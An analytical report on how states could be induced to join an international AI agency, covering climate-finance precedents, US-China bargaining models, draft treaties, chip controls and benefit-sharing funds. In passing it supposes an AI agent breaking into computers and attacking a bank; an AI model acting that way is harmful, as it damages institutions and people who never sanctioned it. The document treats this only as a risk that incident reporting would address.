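At the November 2024 climate summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy about as much as $158 billion did in 2009. The new goal still mixes loans with grants and doesn't specify how much each country should contribute, so the same argument about the totals will probably recur.

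### Ways to make promises more reliable

**Payment in stages** worked for Ukraine's warheads because both sides could count warheads and fuel, and each month's delivery was small. In 2007, five governments tried it with North Korea, promising energy aid worth a million tons of fuel oil, to be delivered as North Korea disabled its plutonium plants. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012) reports that about 745,000 tons' worth arrived before the talks collapsed in 2009. Japan sent none of its share because of an unrelated dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. The two sides also could not agree on how to verify the disabling.

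In a 2012 deal, the United States offered North Korea food in monthly lots of 20,000 tons. North Korea announced a rocket launch less than three weeks later, and the United States suspended the deal before sending any food. Delivering aid in stages limited the donors' losses in these cases, but it could not make North Korea want to disarm.

In **escrow**, a third party holds the payment until the recipient has done its part. The United States and Iran used it in January 1981, when they did not trust each other. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria confirmed that 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money. Most of it went to repay Iran's debts or stayed in reserve for disputed ones. Escrow suits a single event that anyone can observe. The common fund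 that Sælen suggested would work similarly, but donors would have to raise the money early and agree on who decides when to release it.

**Assessed contributions** are set by a formula, while each government decides how much to give in voluntary contributions. The ozone fund assessed its donors and survived early arrears, whereas KEDO relied on voluntary contributions and had to keep asking for money. Assessments work better when there is a penalty for not paying. A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. In 1999 the United States was close to that point and paid enough to keep its vote.

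**Shared control** stops donors from changing the terms alone. Developing countries have half the votes on the ozone fund's committee, but North Korea had no votes on KEDO's board, so the board could stop the oil without North Korea's consent. Shared control does not ensure that donors pay what they pledged, however. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Green Climate Fund's board, but the United States had paid only $1 billion of the $3 billion it pledged in 2014 when a new president stopped the payments in 2017.

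**A right to suspend duties** lets a member respond when payment stops. The ozone treaty has a procedure for this, which probably encouraged donors to keep paying. The 1992 climate convention also says that developing countries' actions will depend on the money they receive, but it has no comparable procedure. The right is useful only while the member can still withhold something the payer wants. Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads in 1995 but had none left in 2014. Other states would have as little leverage over a state with an overwhelming lead in AI.

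## What could bring AI-capable rivals into an AI agency

An AI agency would need both the United States and China, and neither has an overwhelming lead in AI yet. They would be unusual recipients of an inducement because of how much they might have to give up. China and India gave up cheap refrigerants to join the ozone treaty, and Russia gave up almost nothing under Kyoto. But a government that limits its AI development may be giving up the chance to lead in a technology that could decide its economic and military position.

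The United States and China each also have to worry about what the other receives. A large supply of advanced chips in China might threaten the United States in a way that a reactor in Yugoslavia did not. Nobody else can easily compensate them, because they own most of what either would want from an AI deal. They would mainly have to compensate each other, whereas in the ozone regime rich countries compensated poorer ones.

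### Where the two governments stand

In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected both the warnings about AI and the proposed remedy. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, in the fuller quotation given by Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

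Trump's reasons are at least partly competitive. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Chinese president Xi Jinping sounds much more willing. At a summit in Washington on 24 September, he said AI must always remain under human control. On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety, while Trump again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has also been promoting its own new AI organization.

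Neither China nor the United States signed the Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call for control of frontier models. China has given up little so far by supporting cooperation, because while the United States refuses, Xi Jinping does not have to say which Chinese data centers foreign inspectors could enter. China is also behind in AI, so a limit on the most capable models would bind American companies first. Xi may well be sincere, but he would have good reason to say the same things if he were not.

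The two governments took one small step at the September summit, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

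The leaders also extended a trade truce by two months at the September summit. Nothing in the published results made the AI channel conditional on trade, so this was not issue linkage.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expected something like the incident channel. They argued that Trump's taste for bilateral deals could produce a narrow safety agreement with China despite his dislike of international bodies. They also thought he took the danger seriously, because he had said in January 2025 that AI might become "the rabbit that gets away", but his later statements suggest otherwise. Their guess about the form of a deal has held up better, which suggests that an agreement between two governments, with an agency attached later, has a better chance than an agency that starts at the UN.

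### A model of entry into an AI treaty

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can prove what they have been used for, treat the choice as a game between two powers. Each can keep to an agreement that limits AI, or secretly break it and race ahead. Once the other side finds out, it races too. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of cooperating under an agreement that preserves the current balance of power. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
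- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through a war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. A state keeps to the agreement if

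U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < U(C)

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, since winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued every gain in territory and resources equally, and about 1 if they cared only about keeping what they have. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these figures, a state keeps to the agreement as long as its chance of winning is below 74%.

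The decision to join works the same way, except that one side may start with much better odds. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. At the values in Aarne and Petrie's example, racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, so it stays out. As they write, such a leader could still want to join under other plausible values. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

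The weaker side could also offer the leader a concession, which would raise the leader's U(C). With a 20% chance of winning, the weaker side expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from a race. If it gives up something worth slightly more than 0.08, the leader joins and the weaker side still keeps about 0.92. Any concession below 0.73 would leave the weaker side better off than racing, so the leader could hold out for much more than it needs to join.

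The table shows how the range changes, assuming both sides agree on the figures and the weaker side loses as much from a concession as the leader gains.

| Leader's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value of winning | Racing is worth to leader | Leader needs more than | Weaker side would give up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.96 | Nothing | 0.76 |
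| 80% | 0% | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 10% | 3 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

When the leader's odds improve, it demands more, but this does not prevent a deal, because the weaker side becomes more eager for one as its own chances fall. A deal becomes impossible when winning is valuable enough, as in the last row. A deal can also fail when both sides are optimistic about their chances. If the leader puts its own chance at 80% and the weaker side puts its own at 70%, the weaker side will give less than 0.06, which is not enough.

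The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe is unrealistic, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. A government would presumably prefer defeat by another country to the destruction of both. If losing were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the weaker side. The leader would then ask for more, and the weaker side would offer less.

### How the size of the lead affects the terms

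The model also assumes that an agreement preserves the balance of power. A limit on training might not do that, because the weaker side can keep improving until it reaches the limit while the leader waits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a lead that short could disappear soon after a treaty took effect. If an agreement that erased the lead were worth 0.9 to the United States instead of 1, the smallest concession in the 80% case would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

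Finke considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The main question is when to raise the cap. If the leading country is further ahead of the second, Finke expects the terms to track the actual danger more closely, even if such terms have less precedent and are harder to check, provided that the leader mainly wants to reduce the risk. Rivals that are nearly level would presumably want simpler terms, such as a fixed date, because neither could risk a long argument about whether the other had met a condition.

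Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, so members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

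An easy exit is an inducement that costs no money. A president who doubts the danger risks less by signing for five years than forever. But an easy exit also makes a rival's promise less valuable, since the rival could prepare in secret and then give notice. In Finke's scenario no member can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. This incentive works best if countries with advanced AI still need to trade with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

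### What the rivals could offer each other

| Offer | Value to the recipient | Danger to the giver | What the giver can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified restraint | High, if the recipient fears a race | Losing a lead; missing a violation | All of it, by resuming development |
| Relief from chip controls | High for China | High for the United States | Rented computing power and future sales, but not chips already sold |
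| Monitored access to models | Modest for a state with good models of its own | Moderate | Access, but not what users have learned |
| Share of AI profits | Small compared with security | Low | Future payments |
| Security assurances | High, if the recipient believes them | Low | All of them |
| Votes over deployment | High | High, since a rival could block useful systems | Little, if the chips enforce the votes |

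**Restraint** is the most natural thing for rivals to offer each other, because both governments can give it at the same time. It depends on verification. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power, and they point to a Cold War experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of verifying nuclear treaties. Either side can also easily abandon restraint while both keep their chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that keeping the chips could make a collapse of the agreement worse, because each side could immediately use a large stock of computing power for the work it had given up.

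**Chip controls** give the United States its strongest bargaining position. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) lists them among the disputes surrounding the meeting. A new American rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using data centers abroad to get computing power from chips they could not import.

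The rule lets the United States make concessions in small amounts. It could license a particular data center for a limited time, require monitoring there, and let the license lapse if China broke the agreement. Selling chips outright is riskier, because they remain useful for several years, and selling the machines that make chips is riskier still. Relief would also need to come with limits on training, or it would speed up the rival's progress.

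Brundage and Werner argue that export controls have slowed China but can only postpone its development of very powerful AI. If they are right, relief from the controls will be worth less to China every year, and the United States should consider trading it while China still badly needs American chips.

**Access to models** is easier to control. An American company could offer an older model or one built for a narrow purpose such as medical research, restrict what it answers, and cut off access at any time. But an older American model is worth little to a country whose own models are only months behind. The newest one would be worth more, but Chinese developers could use its answers to train their own systems.

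**Profit shares** seem unlikely to sway either government much. Private companies earn the profits, so the government offering a share would first have to tax them, and neither state is likely to accept a strategic disadvantage in exchange for some of the other's income. Profit shares would work better as one part of a larger deal.

**Security assurances** could matter much more. Brundage and Werner want the United States to reassure China that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's hold on power. They fear that without this reassurance, China might neglect safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or target the supply of chips. The United States would give up little by offering it if it has no such intention. But Ukraine's experience shows that a written assurance can offer little protection once the interests of the state that gave it change. A promise not to build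 a particular kind of system would be more convincing, since inspectors could at least partly check it.

**Votes over deployment** would let a rival help decide when companies may release the most capable systems. This addresses the fear that the leader will use AI against everyone else, but it can also produce deadlock. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop running advanced work unless every major power approves regular updates to their rules. Any one of those powers could halt advanced work across the industry by refusing to sign. Some governments might want this arrangement, because frontier development would then need the consent of every major power.

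A concession to the leader could also come from outside AI. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. The White House was still trying to restore normal supplies at the September 2026 summit. Reliable shipments would give the United States something it wants without giving it Chinese AI technology. China could also stop shipments if the United States broke the AI limits, which would help enforce them. But the United States would worry about depending on a rival for rare earths.

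### Why a state that halts its program may want power

The offers divide roughly into benefit-sharing and power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives another state money, medicines or limited access without greatly changing relative power, as with income from an AI-designed drug. Power-sharing gives it technology, security or control rights that do change relative power, such as a copy of a frontier model with no limits on its use. The categories overlap because a large enough payment that the giver cannot stop also makes the recipient more powerful.

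Suppose China agreed to stop developing frontier models while the United States continued, in return for cheap access to American models and a share of the profits. After several years the United States could be far ahead. If it then ended the payments, China could restart its program, but only from a long way behind and without what had been its main source of bargaining power.

A Chinese government that foresaw this would ask for something that would still protect it if the United States changed its mind, perhaps a veto over deployment, copies of the most capable models, or the right to keep a working program ready to restart. The United States would find each of these much harder to give than money. Paying in stages would help only while China could still restart from a competitive position.

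If both countries accept the same limit, neither becomes as dependent on the other's goodwill, so neither needs as much compensation. The leader still loses more and may want a concession, but the two sides do not have to settle how much control the United States should give up to a country that has stopped competing.

### What MIRI's draft agreement offers its members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a full agreement based on equal limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²².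 The Chinese company DeepSeek used somewhat more than 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

Members would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a monitored facility. In return, they would get four main things:

- **Continued use of AI.** Members could keep their chips and run existing models under supervision. Exceptions could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
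- **Trade in chips.** The coalition would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the agreement of both the United States and China.
- **Control.** The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both would also have to approve training runs above the lower limit, wherever they took place.
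- **Independent checks.** Both countries would receive all the information that the coalition's technical body collected, and could use their own intelligence agencies as well.

Scher and colleagues call the right to own and use chips a positive incentive to join. For a country that can already buy chips freely, this works more like a penalty, because the country would lose that access by staying out. For China it could be a real inducement, since membership would allow purchases that American export controls now block. The United States could still veto sales of chip-making machines, which would be the hardest form of relief from those controls to reverse.

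The draft offers the United States less. The United States would get a verified limit on Chinese AI and a veto, but Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up its technological lead. They add no separate concession in return and rely instead on leaders coming to see the danger. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

Leaving would also be much harder than under Finke's terms. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence, other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These rules make a member's promise more reliable, but a government that doubts the danger would see them as a strong reason not to join.

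### The risk of arming a rival

Critics of such offers can point to Atoms for Peace, which helped some countries towards the nuclear weapons it was supposed to discourage. AI may be harder to share safely than reactors, because the chips that run a hospital's models can also run military ones. Payment could also encourage the race it is meant to stop, because governments that expect compensation for slowing down have a reason to build up their programs first. Similarly, some factories produced extra HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, when they could earn carbon credits for destroying it.

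Founders can reduce these risks, but not remove them, by offering access instead of ownership, waiting until verification works, and basing limits on a past date. Rented computing power still helps a rival while the rental lasts, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the speed of connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. But this difference depends on the methods used in 2025, and developers may find ways to train models over slower connections.

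The danger also depends on how soon China would get similar chips without a deal. Selling them under inspection gives away little if China would soon have them anyway, but a great deal if the controls would hold it back by years.

### Promises from a state with an overwhelming lead

A state with a decisive advantage could break its promises without fear of punishment. It could stop payments, ignore votes and withstand sanctions. A weaker state knows this beforehand, so it may reject even a generous offer.

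The obvious answer is to agree before anyone gets that far ahead, and to limit the development that could produce such a lead. Members could also give one another physical control. Scher and colleagues mention three ways of doing this, although they leave them out of their draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters.
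- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

These arrangements would protect the weaker side better than a treaty alone could, but they depend on hardware that neither side can secretly defeat. Aarne and Petrie point out that a flaw in the chips' controls could let one state unlock large numbers of them at once while its rival's chips stayed restricted. That would raise P(W | D), the first violator's chance of winning, and make cheating more tempting. A working switch also lets a rival cripple a country's economy in a crisis. Governments might accept that risk for chips used in research but would find it much harder to accept for chips that run hospitals and banks.

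### Whether shared fear is enough

If both governments became afraid enough of AI, neither might need a payment. While they were enemies, the superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons and signed treaties limiting their own arsenals. Two rivals have one advantage over the large groups in models of pollution. If either leaves the agency, the other will probably resume racing, so neither can expect to benefit for long from the other's restraint.

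In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that sees a high enough risk of catastrophe will prefer not to race, whatever its odds of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and not racing is worth 1, a risk above one in three makes racing the worse choice even for a state that is certain to win. (They print a different formula for this limit, but one in three follows from their inequality.) For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, the threshold is about 17%. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at 10–25%, a range that spans the 17% threshold.

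However, governments act on the risk they perceive, not on the estimates of researchers or company heads, and a government that fears AI may still fear its rival more. Trump has called the danger a hoax. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed AI's value for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

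Fear can reduce the concession a leading state needs to join. With an 80% chance of winning, a state that sees no risk needs a concession worth more than 0.20, while one that sees a 15% risk needs only slightly more than 0.02. A serious AI incident, or convincing test results shared between the two governments, could therefore do as much as a larger offer from China to make a deal acceptable.

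## What could bring developing states into an AI agency

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, they could apply the limits to nearly all of today's leading developers. Other states would still matter, because a developer could avoid the limits by moving to a country that had not accepted them. Most of these states have no frontier developers, so the limits themselves would place little burden on them. But membership would take staff and money they are short of, and many suspect the rules would keep them dependent on foreign technology.

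### What an agency needs from them

The most urgent need is to prevent any country from becoming a refuge for unregulated data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Most poor countries could not become one soon, because a frontier data center needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city, but a middle-income country with spare energy might. In September 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN that his government would not regulate AI preemptively and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. Argentina breaks no agreement by doing this, but the founders of an agency would want it to join before a frontier developer moved there.

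An agency also needs incident reports. An AI agent that breaks into computers may attack a bank in a country with no AI developers, and officials there may be the first to notice. They can warn others only if they recognize what happened and know whom to tell.

Broad membership would make the agency's rules more legitimate. Governments have less reason to respect standards that a few rich states wrote. Most governments have had little chance to take part in AI talks so far. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

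Some states also have physical resources to offer. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than half the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries, so cobalt gives the country less leverage over the AI industry than over electric car makers. Others have cheap energy or land. A country that both rivals trust could host data centers that neither wants the other to control.

Probably only a few dozen countries could host a frontier data center in the next several years, but the agency's legitimacy also depends on the other 150 or so. Because there are so few possible hosts, founders can offer them much more than they offer everyone else.

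### What governments asked for in September 2026

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The table draws on the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

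| Country | What its government said | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Resources |
| DR Congo | Supported a fund to build AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to its minerals | Resources |
| Barbados | Every state should have had the chance to shape the rules | A say |
| South Africa | Africa must help shape the rules, and process more of its own minerals | A say, and resources |
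| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models | Freedom from restrictions |
| Nigeria | Fear should not decide its technological future | Freedom from restrictions |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" | Freedom from restrictions |

Money could satisfy Bangladesh, but Barbados wants a vote, and Nigeria wants AI for its hospitals, schools and farms. Nigeria worries that rules about distant dangers will get in the way, and money would not reassure it. The best way to do so is to regulate only the largest training runs. The agency can then promise in the treaty not to interfere with anything a Nigerian hospital is likely to use.

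Pakistan's position is the most encouraging for an agency. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said Pakistan takes the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, so it objects less to limits on the technology than to who would control it.

The agency's founders could give developing states a say in several kinds of decisions. They could offer these states half the votes on how a fund spends its money, as in the ozone regime, without giving up much strategically. The leading AI states would find it harder to accept developing states voting on safety standards. Letting developing states vote on the release of particular models would mean sharing power with them, which the leading states might not do even with close allies.

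Barbados has also asked for a different kind of control, the right to shut off AI systems it buys. In November its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of purchase. She also agreed that an AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could not get such terms from a large company on its own. An agency could require developers to offer them to every member. This would cost the founders almost no public money, and companies would not have to offer the same terms to non-members.

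Speeches are weak evidence of what would persuade a government to join. In the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no speaker named a sum or promised to accept anything in return. China and India were far more specific about the ozone treaty in 1989.

### Three ways to share the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 2025) divides what the leading states could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

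| What founders share | Examples | Can they withhold it from outsiders? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, training, technical methods | Rented computing power, yes; published data and methods, no | Each is of little use without the others, and some could help build dangerous systems |
| Access | Cheaper subscriptions, subsidized applications, open models | Hosted models, yes; open models, no | Users need devices, electricity and internet |
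| Money | Cash, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Yes | Companies and their shareholders may resist |

Price is a barrier to AI access in low-income countries. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average income in those countries. AI companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though customers in rich countries might then pose online as residents of poor ones.

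Dennis and colleagues treat attaching conditions to benefits as a choice. A government that wants to reduce poverty might attach none, while one that wants other states to adopt safety standards could limit the benefits to states that comply. They warn that conditions can become coercion, and that a country that builds its services around foreign AI will be worse off than before if the provider cuts it off. This risk gives developing states a good reason to want votes in the agency as well as access to AI.

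### Plans that make benefits conditional

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states willing to follow its rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep dangerous systems from outsiders. The states that gained most from AI would fund the sharing, and recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. If a member broke the rules, the others could expel it and cut off its supply of frontier hardware and software.

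O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they receive, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But a recipient could leave the agency and keep any chips or copies of models it had been given. As with offers to China, rented computing power and hosted models are safer to share, though they make the recipient more dependent.

Belfield relies only on access to chips as an incentive. Under a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not certified. To be certified, a state would have to regulate frontier training to the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. A state that failed to do so could regain access by complying later.

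The agreement would need only a few suppliers to start. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, and the main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By contrast, each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that broke the rules would soon be hurt by losing access to new ones.

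For a country that can already buy advanced chips, this plan is a penalty for staying out, like the chip rules in MIRI's draft. A government planning a large data center would lose a great deal, while one whose universities buy a few dozen chips would lose almost nothing. Belfield acknowledges that critics may find the agreement as arrogant and unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A country with few chips cannot be a compute haven, so the agency's founders can prevent havens even in countries that never join, as long as chip suppliers cooperate and smuggling stays small. The founders need inducements mainly for what they cannot get through chip controls, such as incident reports and a willingness to treat the rules as legitimate.

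The United States came close to a system like Belfield's in January 2025, when President Joe Biden's administration published a rule that let close allies import advanced chips freely and blocked China and other adversaries. Most other countries, including India and the Gulf states, faced a default cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which they could raise by signing an agreement with Washington. Donald Trump's administration abandoned the rule that May, before its main limits took effect, so it is unknown how many governments would have signed.

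*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety" and sets out what recipient countries need before they can use the benefits. Its condition therefore concerns how safely a benefit can be shared. An agency's founders could also require recipients to join, but that would fit awkwardly with the framework's main aim of reaching the billions of people AI might otherwise leave out.

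### The proposed UN fund

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion. The fund would aim to give the least prepared countries a basic level of skills, computing power, data and usable models within two to four years. In February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

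$3 billion is very little by the industry's standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in about a day and a half.

Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $31,000 each in 2025. At that price, the fund could buy around 96,000 if it spent everything on chips, or 48,000 if half the money went on buildings, networks, power supplies and training. Sharing the 48,000 equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable would give each about 520. A country could use 520 chips to run existing models for its government and universities, and to adapt some of those models to local languages, but it could not train a frontier model.

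Each of the 92 recipients would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year over four years. That annual amount is more than ten times what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme spends on an average country.

Raising the money is the main obstacle. All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The Cali Fund for genetic data also relies on voluntary payments from companies, and it has raised almost nothing. The UN's report cites an airline ticket charge that has helped raise over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but in France, which has raised the most from it, the charge is a mandatory tax on passengers.

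Vaccine bonds are a better model. Donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10–20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine programme gets the money at once. This reduces the risk that donors will lose interest after recipients have joined. Investors would not buy the bonds without the pledges, though, so some governments would still have to commit first.

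The fund was still a proposal in November 2026, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The allAfrica and Xinhua reports on the summit mention no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

### Shared chips, American exports and China's new organization

Participants in Bridgetown proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide the pools together. The summit's call to action also urged more AI investment in developing countries. Finland's account links that investment to the September call for control of frontier models, which Finland's president had helped write (Telecompaper's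 *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Investment in developing countries and control of frontier models are therefore on the same agenda, but nobody has yet made one conditional on the other.

The United States offers AI mainly as an export. Its export bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2024 the government announced a $100 million partnership for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. American officials have presented such exports as a way to counter Chinese influence, so a buyer might have to prove that it will keep the chips away from China. It does not have to join an international agency, which Trump opposes.

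China has founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its stated aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no inspections, limits on training or guaranteed supplies of technology. If WAICO requires as little as this suggests, the 29 signatures are little evidence of how many governments would accept binding rules from China or anyone else.

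### Whether these offers would attract members

Offering access to models is less of an inducement when many good models are free. Developers, especially in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of them are only some months behind the frontier.

Suppose an agency's rules impose a burden of 4 units on a state, and the agency offers it a package worth 10, of which 8 is access to an advanced model. If the state could get 7 of that 8 from a free model without joining, the package adds only 3, which is less than the burden, so the state stays out. The agency would do better to offer computing power, because even a free model needs chips to run on, and the founders can reserve those for members.

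Competition between sponsors could force the agency to offer states more. Suppose the agency's package is worth 10 to a state, and the state loses 4 by following the agency's rules, so it gains 6 by joining. China's organization then offers it 7 without any rules. If the state can join only one, the agency must raise its offer to more than 11. If the state can join both, China's offer makes no difference, and any package worth more than 4 is enough.

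So far, states do not seem to have to choose between rival initiatives. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July and signed the Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call in September. Founders should therefore not demand exclusive loyalty, because that would set off a bidding war over countries that could otherwise take part in both. Competition over chips is harder to avoid. If China begins exporting large numbers of good AI chips, a state that fails Belfield's certification could buy from China instead. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem when both offered reactors.

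Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that US-China rivalry will leave developing countries choosing between the two powers' suppliers, with little power over either. They want these countries to bargain together. Competition can get a country a better price, but it is less likely to get it a vote, since neither sponsor needs to give up control to match the other's offer.

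As proposed, the UN fund would give countries no incentive to join an agency, because it would award grants according to need, whether or not a country was a member. The fund could still help members comply, since a government with no trained staff cannot report incidents. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, so many of them would start with almost nothing in place.

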